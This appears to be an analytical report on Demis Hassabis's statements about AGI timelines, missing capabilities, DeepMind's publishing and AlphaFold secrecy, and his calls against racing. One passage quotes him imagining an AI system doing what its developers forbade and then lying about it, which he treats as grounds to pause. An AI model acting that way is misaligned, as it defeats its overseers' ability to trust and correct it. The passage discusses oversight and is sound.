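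1. Starting from the current position, it follows a path through positions it has already examined, choosing at each one the move with the highest score (see below).
2. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
3. The program uses that evaluation to update the average result of every move on the path.
4. After a set number of repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often.

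The score in step 1 is:

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* ÷ (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the network's first estimate of how promising the move is, *N* is the number of moves the program has tried from that position, and *n* is the number of times it has tried this move. The constant *c* controls how much the program explores. Training then adjusts the network to bring its first estimates closer to the search results, which makes the next search more efficient.

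With a language model, the "position" is a problem plus the reasoning so far, and a "move" is the next step in the argument. Suppose the model suggests three next steps in a geometry problem, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search has tried A six times with an average result of 0.3, B twice with an average of 0.5, and C once with a result of 0.2. If *c* is 1, the scores are about 0.56 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.35 for C. The program will explore B next, although the model gave A the highest probability. This lets the search reach ideas that the model would rarely produce by itself.

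Patel pointed out that running a large model at every step is expensive. Hassabis replied that computing power keeps getting cheaper and that a better model needs less search. The harder problem is deciding what counts as a good result, because an essay or a business plan has no final score as a game does. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, similarly calls the real world messy and unbounded compared with games in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*. Hassabis accepted that good results are hard to define outside games but thought that scientists can usually specify a goal. For instance, AlphaFold's developers could assume that a protein settles into a low-energy shape.

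### Whether reasoning models are what he asked for

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, about six months after Patel's interview. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the steps end in a correct answer, and it learns to check its work and abandon approaches that fail.

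This matches much of what Hassabis had wanted. He had talked about chaining lines of reasoning together and bringing DeepMind's older reinforcement learning back into large models. But a typical reasoning model writes a single line of thought and itself determines when to backtrack, whereas AlphaZero tracks many branches and compares their scores.

Hassabis acknowledged the connection in *Agents, AGI & The Next Big Scientific Breakthrough*, a 29 April 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. He described the thinking modes of current models as aspects of AlphaGo "coming back now". He said DeepMind was also looking again at Monte Carlo tree search, which suggests that the method was not yet a standard part of Gemini.

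Some of DeepMind's specialised systems are closer to the original plan. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, combines a language model with AlphaZero's method of learning and uses a proof checker to verify its proofs. AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary search to produce programs, which other software scores. Both work on problems whose answers a computer can check.

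Hassabis's 2024 judgement was therefore mostly right. Language models improved a great deal once developers added reasoning and reinforcement learning. He doesn't deserve sole credit for the idea, because Patel had suggested tree search in his question and a rival released the first product based on it.

### The odds he has given

The table compares Hassabis's answers about new ideas with the forecast he gave in the same interview.

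| Date | Source | Does AGI need new ideas? | Forecast for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Patel | "You need both", as a loose bet | Within a decade, or 2030 if on track |
| July 2025 | Fridman | 50/50 | 50% by 2030 |
| December 2025 | Axios | Probably one or two breakthroughs | 5–10 years |
| January 2026 | Kantrowitz | Probably one or two breakthroughs | 5–10 years |
| Early April 2026 | Versolexis | 50/50 | "Very good chance" within 5 years |
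| Late April 2026 | Y Combinator | 50/50, and no more than two | About 2030 |

In December, Axios quoted Hassabis as saying he meant breakthroughs on the level of the transformer or AlphaGo, not the innovation that goes on all the time. According to Business Insider, he said in the same interview that scaling current systems "could be the entirety of the AGI system". Business Insider also paraphrased him confusingly, as saying both that scaling alone will likely be enough and that he suspects one or two other breakthroughs will be necessary. His own words are consistent if he thought scaling might be enough but probably wouldn't be.

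He leaned the same way at Davos, where he said he would choose the camp expecting one or two big innovations "if you were to push me" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). Someone who put the odds at 55% or 60% could say this one month and "50/50" another, so the differences in the table may be small.

But his forecasts changed with these answers. When he gave even odds that breakthroughs were needed, he expected AGI around 2030, and when he thought they probably were, he said five to ten years. This helps explain his longer forecasts in December and January. It doesn't explain why he became less confident in scaling just after Gemini 3 had done so well, and he hasn't said.

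Hassabis's two examples of a breakthrough, AlphaGo and the transformer, both date from the 15 years after DeepMind's founding. As a rough estimate, if such ideas arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 1 − *e*^(−2/3), or about 49%, and the chance of at least two is about 14%. Someone sure that AGI needs two more breakthroughs should therefore not expect it within five years. Many more people work on AI now, which could raise the rate considerably. But ideas also take time to develop, and ChatGPT came five years after the transformer.

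Hassabis has sometimes allowed for more than two breakthroughs. In a Bloomberg interview summarised by the website Stellar Moments, he said AGI might need one or two, or "maybe a small handful, less than five". He also put the odds that transformers alone would be enough at 50/50.

### The missing capabilities

The abilities on Hassabis's lists are more specific than the number of breakthroughs, and several have changed since 2024.

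| Capability | When he called it missing or necessary | Progress since |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of reasoning, with search | February 2024, January 2025 | Mostly supplied by reasoning models; tree search only in some systems |
| Memory of earlier conversations and events | February 2024 to April 2026 | Partly supplied by longer inputs and personalisation |
| Long-term planning | January 2025 to April 2026 | Not supplied by April 2026 |
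| Consistency | January 2025 to September 2026 | Not supplied by September 2026 |
| World models | July 2025, January 2026 | Partly supplied by Veo and Genie |
| Continual learning | December 2025 to April 2026 | Not supplied by April 2026 |
| Inventing hypotheses | February 2024 to April 2026 | Not shown, despite the proofs of autumn 2026 |

The categories overlap. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes his January 2025 list, which includes reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. It also notes that he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" to mean continual learning. If so, he may have been describing continual learning as a gap for longer than the table suggests.

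Continual learning is the one he has stressed most since late 2025. Training a released model further only on new material can damage what it learned earlier, because the same weights store both. Developers get around this by putting new information into the context window, the text and other data that a model can use while it answers.

Hassabis told Y Combinator that this was like using "duct tape". He compared the context window to human working memory, which holds about seven digits, while a model's window may hold a million tokens or more. But the model keeps everything, including what is unimportant or wrong, and finding the relevant part takes computing power. A million tokens also cover only about 20 minutes of live video.

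According to the transcript on Versolexis, Hassabis offered Stebbings a possible solution. He said that the brain replays the day's memories, probably during sleep, and fits some of them into what it already knows, and that he had thought for a while that AI might need something similar. He said almost the same thing at the Singularity Summit in 2010, and it is one of the most consistent ideas in his interviews. He also told Kantrowitz that AlphaGo Zero could keep building on what it already knew, although nobody knew whether its methods would work outside games.

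Google had just released Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini use a person's own data. Hassabis called it "baby steps", because he wanted the model itself to change over time. He said nobody had solved that problem.

### Whether the claim could turn out wrong

Developers have since built much of the reasoning ability that Hassabis said was missing in 2024, yet he still spoke of one or two breakthroughs in 2026. One reason is that he now uses "scaling" more broadly. In February 2024 he mainly meant larger models and more data, with planning to be added on top. By July 2025 he was describing three kinds of scaling to Fridman: the main training run, the further training that follows it, and the time a model spends thinking before it answers. He now treated reasoning as an existing method that developers could scale, no longer as a missing invention.

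If every advance becomes part of the existing methods in this way, the number still to come can stay at one or two indefinitely. The boundary between scaling and a breakthrough is also vague. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling "also involves innovation". He told Fridman that reasoning models were a new paradigm but didn't say whether they counted as a breakthrough on the level of the transformer.

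Hassabis gave Patel no number in 2024. In these interviews, he first said "one or two" in July 2025, and by April 2026 he had not described anything new as a breakthrough of that size, so it is not suspicious that his count stayed the same for those nine months.

If AGI turned out to need four new ideas on the level of the transformer, Hassabis would have been wrong to tell Y Combinator that it needed no more than two. But his 50/50 odds allow for either scaling alone or one more breakthrough, so neither outcome would prove him wrong.

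Hassabis could make the claim easier to test by saying in advance what result would show that each gap had been closed. For continual learning, developers might teach a released model an unfamiliar board game by playing it with the model for a week. A month later, they would check whether the model still played well without notes and had lost none of its other skills. Hassabis would also have to say whether a solution that used only longer context windows counted as scaling or as a breakthrough.

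### The case for scaling alone

Supporters of scaling can point to Hassabis's past predictions. He once thought that learning concepts would need another breakthrough and that understanding everyday physics would need a body or a robot. Large models then learned a good deal of both from text and video. He may be making the same mistake about planning or memory. This is a strong reason not to be confident that something is missing. But reasoning is a counterexample, because developers had to change how they trained the models as well as make them larger.

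Scaling might also lead to the new ideas by making AI systems good enough at research to find the missing algorithms themselves. In his conversation with Fridman, Hassabis proposed a test of this, which was whether such a system could have invented the transformer in 2017. He doubted that AlphaEvolve could have made such a large leap. OpenAI's later proof about matrix multiplication makes such a leap more plausible, although it answered a question that mathematicians had already asked.

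In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Hassabis's colleague Genewein (2026) lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, new technological paradigms, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. The essay is about what happens after AGI, but it treats scaling and new ideas as complementary, much as Hassabis does.

Returns from scaling are also disputed. Hassabis told Stebbings that each early generation of language models had almost doubled in performance and that this had to slow down, but he still called the returns "very substantial". A scaling law predicts something like this slowdown, since each further tenfold increase in scale removes a smaller absolute amount of error. Slower progress is therefore weak evidence that the method is about to fail.

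### The disagreement with Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, takes nearly the opposite view to the supporters of scaling. He considers large language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments concerns errors that build up as a model writes. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is:

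(1 − *e*)^*n*

If a model has a 0.1% chance of error on each token and never recovers from a mistake, a 1,000-token answer has only a 37% chance of staying correct. The assumption that it never recovers is weak, because reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. A longer answer can therefore be more reliable than a short one.

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He favours world models that learn from video and other sensory data and predict the important features of what happens next without generating every detail.

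Hassabis agrees with part of this. He told Stebbings that AGI might need breakthroughs in world models, and he has said it will have to plan in the physical world. But he expects developers to build these abilities on top of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as Gemini. He told Kantrowitz that the only debate is whether foundation models will be "a key component or the only component" of AGI, and he told Y Combinator that he couldn't imagine the field discovering in a couple of years that they had been a dead end.

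The success of reasoning models supports Hassabis, because developers made them by extending language models, but it doesn't settle what AGI will need. The two men may also be talking about different things. LeCun mainly criticizes systems that predict text, while Hassabis's "foundation models" also learn from images, sound and video. If a future AGI used a large video model and very little text, both men could claim to have been right.

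### Google's interest in the answer

Hassabis is open about the advantage Google would have if AGI needs more breakthroughs. He told Fridman that about 80–90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI had come from Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind. In April 2026 he told Stebbings it was about 90%. If AGI needed more, he said, "I would back us" to make them. He also expected laboratories that could invent new algorithms to pull ahead, because "all the juice is being wrung out" of the last set of ideas. In January he had used the same image to reassure Kantrowitz that there was plenty more to get out of existing methods.

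The scaling half of his position suits Google too. In 2024 he told Patel that Google would probably have the most computing power of any research laboratory that year. A company strong in both research and computing power has a reason to say that AGI needs both. That doesn't make the claim false, and DeepMind was combining neural networks with search long before it had a commercial chatbot.

The even split of effort would be better evidence that he believes it, because research with uncertain results is expensive. He told Fridman in July 2025 that about half of DeepMind's resources went to new ideas, the same share he had cited to Patel. But he didn't say whether he meant staff, money or computing power, and DeepMind's UK accounts don't separate the two kinds of work.

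His confidence in Google's researchers has also become harder to justify. To show Fridman how strong they were, he named Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, who left for OpenAI in June 2026. In April he named Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals while telling Y Combinator how Google had invented a way to compress large models into small ones. Both left Google in August.

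## Science first: the stated mission and what DeepMind publishes

Google benefits if AGI needs new ideas, and DeepMind earned its reputation for producing them through published research. Hassabis has always described DeepMind's purpose in nearly the same words, as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. DeepMind's sharing of its research with other scientists has changed much more. It gave away AlphaFold 2 in 2021, published AlphaFold 3 without its code in 2024 and, according to press reports, was delaying some papers by six months in 2025.

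### The two-step mission

At a Google event in 2015, Hassabis said the idea behind DeepMind was to create "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI", IBTimes UK reported. DeepMind then had just over 100 research scientists. Hassabis restated the mission at the British Museum that November, at Stanford in June 2026 and to the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026.

| Date | Source | The mission | Comparison |
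|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | IBTimes UK | "Solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else" | Apollo |
| November 2015 | Bell | "Solve intelligence", then use the technology "to help us solve everything else" | Apollo |
| June 2026 | McDowell | "Step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else" | CERN |
| October 2026 | Cheng | "Step one, solve intelligence"; "Step two, solve everything else" | None |

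Hassabis told the Stanford audience that DeepMind might go back to the slogan, so the company seems to have stopped using it officially. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's home page had the motto "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" and a description that still mentioned "solving intelligence".

The order of work within step one has changed. In 2015 Hassabis said DeepMind wanted to understand the human mind "and then" recreate it artificially. At Stanford he said solving intelligence had meant building AGI and "ideally also" understanding intelligence on the way. The success of language models may explain the change, since developers built them without first working out how people use language. He is still curious about the mind, and in both years he named consciousness, creativity and dreams as mysteries that AI might help explain.

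Step two of the mission, solving "everything else", was always vague. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he had specifically meant science and medicine. But at the British Museum he said DeepMind was working on recommendation systems "in all sorts of forms", and IBTimes UK mentioned YouTube as a likely user. "Everything else" is broad enough to include a chatbot, so Gemini doesn't contradict the mission.

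Neither of the 2026 versions includes the Apollo comparison. In June Hassabis said he would have preferred to build AGI in a research facility "perhaps like a CERN", the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. Apollo was one country's attempt to beat another to the Moon. Hassabis probably chose Apollo in 2015 for its ambition rather than the contest, but CERN fits his recent complaints about competition better.

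### What he means by the scientific method

Hassabis often says that developers should build AI by the scientific method, which for him includes running controlled experiments. For example, to test whether a program learns a game faster by replaying its past attempts, researchers train one version with replay and one without, keeping everything else the same. They repeat the training several times because chance affects each run. If the version with replay scores higher by more than the usual variation between runs, replay probably helps.

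Games suit this approach because they have a built-in measure of progress. "It's very easy to measure progress, because most games have scores," Hassabis said in 2015, according to Bell. He gave the same reason to Patel in 2024 and at Stanford in 2026.

He chooses scientific problems in a similar way, he told his Google colleague James Manyika in their *Daedalus* interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He looks for a problem with too many possible answers to check one by one, enough data or a good enough simulator for a system to learn from, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. An average protein, for example, could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, compared with about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions in Go. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures, which was just enough data to learn from, and the system could try to minimise a protein's energy.

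Hassabis also uses the phrase to mean understanding a system before relying on it. He told Manyika that researchers should study what AI can do, where it fails and what risks it poses, then use that knowledge to design safeguards and monitor how well they work. He contrasted this with a "hacker mentality" of "building first and asking questions later". He said that mentality had its place but was wrong for something as consequential as AI.

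DeepMind's work on games and proteins fits his description of experiments well, but its work on chatbots is much harder to reconcile with putting understanding first. Gemini was already on the market in February 2024 when Patel asked whether researchers could find the part of a network where learning to code improved its reasoning in language. Hassabis said their techniques weren't yet sophisticated enough. At Stanford he acknowledged that progress in AI was "running ahead of the understanding of it", which he blamed on competition.

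### "We generally publish almost everything"

At the British Museum in 2015, an audience member asked Hassabis why DeepMind published its code and whether he worried about it falling into the wrong hands. According to Bell, he replied, "We generally publish almost everything." He added that this might change and that DeepMind would have to consider later work "on a case-by-case basis", but he thought sharing knowledge was how humanity could advance as quickly as possible.

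DeepMind published a great deal. In 2022 it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and Google, Sifted reported, citing figures from the search company Zeta Alpha. This figure measures influence and doesn't show what share of its research DeepMind kept private. In February 2024 Hassabis told Patel that the company had published "thousands of papers", and he named AlphaFold as an example of work it had made open.

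### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in 2021. It also worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute to put about 200 million predicted protein structures in a free database. Hassabis said at Stanford that three million researchers in 190 countries used AlphaFold. He accepted that the structures would have been very valuable as private property, but said no single organisation could have followed up more than a fraction of them. He also felt DeepMind should give something back because it had trained the system on public data. He said Google's executives agreed easily.

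AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. It also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs, which makes it more useful to pharmaceutical companies. This time DeepMind published no code. Researchers had to use a website that allowed only non-commercial work and limited them to ten predictions a day, later twenty. They could choose small molecules from a fixed list but couldn't enter their own, according to the trade publication GEN.

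More than 1,000 scientists had signed a letter of protest by the end of the month. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). DeepMind did supply pseudocode, a readable outline of the algorithms that computers can't run. By the letter's estimate, turning this into a working program would take months.

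In the comments under the article, one reader defended Google and calculated that a dozen students with accounts could run about 7,000 predictions a month. That would be enough for many biologists, but it wouldn't let anyone test a new drug molecule that wasn't on the list. Another reader said DeepMind had never released the code for AlphaZero either, so chess enthusiasts had rebuilt it from the paper. A third said the enthusiasts' version had since overtaken the original. Others can sometimes reproduce a system from a good description, but it takes a lot of extra work.

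DeepMind's stated reason for withholding the code was largely commercial. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021, was already using AlphaFold 3 with drug companies when the paper appeared. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, said the company had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", according to an opinion article published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology.

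Soon after the protest began, DeepMind and Isomorphic said they were working on a release for academics within six months. DeepMind published the code within that time, in November 2024, a few weeks after Hassabis and Jumper won the Nobel Prize. McKay, in *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*, called the decision "a significant pivot". The terms were still much tighter than "open source" usually implies. Data Phoenix reported that academics had to apply for the weights, that DeepMind could reject applications, and that the licence covered only some non-commercial uses.

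Isomorphic has shared even less about its own drug design system, IsoDDE. Its February 2026 announcement offered "a glimpse at a subset" of what the system could do (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Clinical Laboratory International noted that the technical report gave test results but little about the design or training.

| System | What outside researchers received | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, from 2021 | Paper, code and a free database of structures | Few |
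| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Paper, pseudocode and a website | Daily limit, fixed list of small molecules, no commercial use |
| AlphaFold 3, November 2024 | Code, and weights for approved academics | No commercial use |
| IsoDDE, February 2026 | Test results | Method mostly secret |

Drug companies normally keep their best tools private, so IsoDDE's secrecy is not surprising. AlphaFold 3 is more awkward for Hassabis, because both of his reasons for giving away AlphaFold 2 still applied: it was trained on public data, and it had more uses than one company could follow up. The main difference was that Isomorphic now had a business to protect.

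### The stricter rules reported in 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent, new data shows*, wrote that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

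DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research elsewhere. It didn't say how many papers it had delayed or stopped.

The rules may have hurt DeepMind's recruitment. It hired 49% of the advanced AI researchers and engineers that major laboratories recruited in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26, according to data that the company Zeki gave Nolan. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter rules. But rivals were offering large sums and shares that might soon become valuable, so the rules were probably only one cause.

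### Whether secrecy was a safety measure

Withholding research can be the responsible choice, and Hassabis allowed for it in 2015. The question was about code falling into the wrong hands, so misuse was an obvious reason for the exceptions he mentioned. He made that argument directly to Patel in 2024, asking how supporters of open-source AI would stop criminals or hostile states from repurposing a general-purpose model. He said he hadn't heard a convincing answer.

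This is a good argument for keeping Gemini's weights private. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and anyone with enough skill can train the safeguards out. The argument is also compatible with DeepMind's release of Gemma, its less powerful open models.

Safety is a poor explanation for withholding AlphaFold 3's code. *Nature*'s editor listed biosecurity among the factors the journal considers when authors withhold code. But GEN reported Jumper as saying that DeepMind and Isomorphic had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small additional risk. Kohli cited Isomorphic's business. The later licence also suggests a business reason, because a ban on commercial use would stop a law-abiding drug company more reliably than it would stop someone making a weapon.

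The 2025 rules are harder to judge. A six-month delay could protect the public if a paper revealed a security flaw that OpenAI needed time to fix. It would do little to prevent the misuse of a new training method, which would still become public six months later, but it would give Google a lead over its rivals. Hiding results in which Google's models did badly would make it harder for outsiders to assess those models.

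DeepMind's commercial exceptions don't contradict what Hassabis said in 2015, because he never said safety would be the only reason for an exception. But they do depart from the principle he gave, that sharing knowledge lets humanity advance as quickly as possible, since an embargo of this kind works by slowing other people down.

### Science and products after 2023

DeepMind's staff also noticed the change in its work. "The early premise was that you'd only be researching," one person told Sifted. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

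In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold 2 paper's authors over the previous year. Some moved to Gemini projects, but others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic. By August, 13 of the 29 authors had left DeepMind. Zeki also found that the company was gaining specialists in machine learning for science, so it hadn't simply replaced scientific work with chatbots.

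Hassabis has said he would have preferred a slower route. At Stanford he described AGI researchers working together in a CERN-like facility, criticising each other's ideas and making sure they understood each step. He said AGI might have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime they could have built specialised systems like AlphaFold to cure diseases. He said DeepMind had been doing this until chatbots made language models commercially important.

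AlphaFold supports Hassabis's account of DeepMind's early work. But the company he describes already belonged to Google and was working on recommendation systems. His remark about a ten-year delay may also help explain his old forecasts. Ten years after 2030 is 2040, the earliest date implied by the 2015 Edge essay. If he was then expecting AGI to come from patient laboratory work, the arrival of chatbots would be a good reason to shorten his forecast. He hasn't made this connection, and it would contradict his claim that his forecast hardly changed.

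Hassabis regrets the commercial race, but he also evidently likes competition. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," he said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, was surprised by how effectively Hassabis and Google had fought back against OpenAI. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), people had noticed that Hassabis was a scientist but had underestimated his background in selling video games.

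### Isomorphic Labs and the move of August 2026

When Hassabis gave up running DeepMind in August 2026, he told staff he would spend more time on Isomorphic. He wrote that he had always thought improving people's health should be AI's "No. 1 application", according to Reuters. His earlier statements mostly support that claim. At the British Museum he called health care "one of the main application areas" for DeepMind, and he put health first when Manyika asked what benefits he most wanted from his work.

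The move brings his job closer to step two of the mission, but not to the open science of AlphaFold 2. Isomorphic Labs, which has investors to repay, described its models as "proprietary" when it announced its funding round in May. Better predictions of protein structure are also only one part of making a drug. The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted by GEN in 2024, wrote that these predictions don't identify what a drug should target or make the drug more likely to survive the bloodstream and the liver.

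Hassabis told a Stanford student how he hoped Isomorphic, a private company, could still help everyone. If AI cut the cost of developing a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less, Isomorphic could earn money from diseases common in rich countries and treat neglected diseases without needing a return. The company was still preparing for its first human trial, so it had no drug revenue to test the plan. Hassabis also said AI companies should stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and "actually cure cancer", and that there ought to be 20 AlphaFolds by now.

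## Warnings against racing and calls for oversight, before and after ChatGPT

Hassabis says commercial competition pushed AI research off the slower, more scientific route he wanted. He urged caution before ChatGPT came out and has kept doing so while Google released models faster. His view of who would have to slow down has changed most. In 2022 he thought DeepMind itself might need to pause as AGI approached, but by 2026 he supported a general pause only if the whole world joined in.

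Racing here means developing or releasing AI faster than the developer thinks is safe, because rivals might otherwise get ahead. Hassabis sometimes uses the word more loosely to mean any intense competition.

### One team, and a pause near the end

Hassabis first hoped to avoid a race by bringing the best AI developers together in a single team, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby describes him imagining elite scientists in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project. The founding of OpenAI in 2015 ended that hope. Hassabis was angry because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had attended a private DeepMind meeting on safety and heard the company's plans.

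A single team would have removed the pressure to cut corners, but it would also have left DeepMind without competition. The plan is therefore not evidence of whether Hassabis would hold back if a rival were close behind.

In 2017 Hassabis endorsed the Asilomar principles, one of which is that developers should cooperate to avoid skimping on safety. He was more specific in March 2022, when Hannah Fry asked on DeepMind's podcast whether the company ever had a responsibility to "hit pause". "Potentially," he said. He said he had always imagined that, close to AGI, the best course might be to stop improving the systems and analyse them in minute detail, perhaps even to prove their limits mathematically. He wanted the world's best scientists to help, and had told Terence Tao that this work was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis.

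Fry had asked about DeepMind, and Hassabis's answer didn't depend on what other companies did. But it was an easy answer to give at the time. DeepMind had no chatbot on the market to withdraw, and the pause was probably years away, since Hassabis said in the same interview that he wouldn't be very surprised if AGI arrived in "the next decade or two".

### The TIME interview and Google's releases in 2023

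"I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," Hassabis said in TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (12 January 2023). He was rejecting an old Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release products first and fix problems later. He said AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and urged his competitors to be more careful. "Not everybody is thinking about those things," he said, comparing some developers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

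Perrigo later quoted the warning as coming from his first interview with Hassabis, in November 2022. ChatGPT had not yet come out, so Hassabis was not simply reacting to a rival's success. Readers could easily take the warning as a complaint about OpenAI, though, because the article quotes it shortly after describing ChatGPT's success.

At that time Google could reasonably claim to be following his advice. By the end of 2020 it had a chatbot, Meena, that could hold a believable conversation, and it later showed a successor, LaMDA, according to The Decoder. Google released neither as a product, mainly citing safety. The Decoder suspected other reasons too. An obvious one is that a chatbot that answers questions directly might reduce clicks on search advertisements.

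Google's caution ended within weeks. Later in January, *The New York Times* reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. On 6 February the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, and an advertisement for it included a false answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March and to most of the world in May, then released Gemini in December.

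Hassabis took over Google's combined AI unit in late April, after Bard came out, so he was not in charge of its release. DeepMind moved more slowly with its own chatbot, Sparrow. He told TIME that Sparrow might enter a private test during 2023 and that the company was first teaching it to cite its sources. "It's right to be cautious," he said. Sparrow never became a public product. About seven months after taking the job, he led the launch of Gemini, and from then on a warning about hasty releases also applied to his own work.

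DeepMind had already faced a similar choice over whether to publish research. In 2022 it found that developers could train more capable large language models with the same computing power by making them smaller and using more data. Its staff discussed whether publishing this work, called Chinchilla, would help less scrupulous companies. They published it, partly because, as Hassabis told TIME, "we weren't the only people to know". He later used much the same argument against pausing alone, that one company's restraint achieves little if others can go ahead.

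### "This is wartime"

About five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." The *Book review* quotes him as saying that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Comparing the competition to an invasion makes it seem forced on Google, although in February the company had chosen to release a chatbot it had previously thought too risky.

That spring, Hassabis also refused to sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems. He told Mallaby that a pause by the signatories alone would be useless, because the whole world, including China, would have to stop, and someone would have to monitor the pause.

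His second objection would apply even if everyone did stop. Chips and data centres would keep improving during a long moratorium. When it ended, a talented programmer working at home might have as much computing power as a data centre has today, and many more people could join the race. He preferred the existing situation, in which "there are only a few leading actors, and we all know each other". The objection is serious for a ten-year pause but much weaker for a six-month one, when chips would improve only a little. Governments could also restrict chips during a longer pause.

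Hassabis also complained to Mallaby about the commercial mood. He compared it to a gold rush, called it "kind of vulgar" and criticised people who had moved from cryptocurrency to AI. His criticism was of other people in Silicon Valley and did not include Google, which had far more money to spend than most of them.

He sounded less combative in February 2024, when Patel asked what observation would make him stop training Gemini 2. Hassabis said he could imagine a system doing something its developers had told it not to do and then lying about it. "Then you would ideally pause," he said, until they understood why. As in 2022, he attached no condition about rivals. But he was describing a pause in one project after a specific warning sign, which would give up much less than stopping because AGI is getting close.

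### From cutting corners to Davos

In April 2025 Hassabis told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that racing was good for progress but might give "certain actors" a reason to cut corners on safety. He didn't say whether those actors included Google. He wanted the leading companies and countries to coordinate more.

When Fridman interviewed Hassabis that July, they talked at length about Google's place in the race to AGI. Hassabis spoke as a competitor, expressed confidence in Google's researchers, and made it clear that Google was trying to win.

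By January 2026 he was welcoming delay. Shortages of memory chips and a decline in open research were slowing AI progress, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* quotes him as saying "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". Days later, at Davos with Dario Amodei, he said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting" so that society could prepare, but that this would need coordination, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. He was sure the technical risks were solvable if the best minds had time to work on them together, but said it would be "much harder" to make the systems safe if projects were racing each other.

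Earlier in the session, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked how Google had caught up with OpenAI. Hassabis credited "intensity and focus" and a "startup mentality", and said Google was getting used to "shipping our models more and more quickly". He didn't connect this with his later remarks about racing, and she didn't ask him to.

When Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope for AGI to take longer, either Hassabis or Amodei replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The session's automatic transcript attributes the reply to Hassabis, while Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* attributes it to Amodei. The difference matters little here, since Hassabis had already said something similar.

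His strongest statement came in a separate Davos interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. She asked whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if every other company and country agreed to one. "I think so," he replied, according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* He said he had always dreamed of scientists collaborating on the last steps to AGI, with philosophers, economists and others involved. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

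Hassabis supported a pause in a hypothetical where the hardest problem, getting everyone to agree, was already solved. Headlines that say he supports a pause omit most of this answer. He didn't say how long the pause should last or whether it would cover chips. If chips kept improving, the objection he made to Mallaby would still apply.

| Date | Source | His warning or complaint | Google's part in it |
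|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Fry | DeepMind might need to pause near AGI | DeepMind is the company that might pause |
| January 2023 | TIME | Competitors should be more careful | Not named as a cause |
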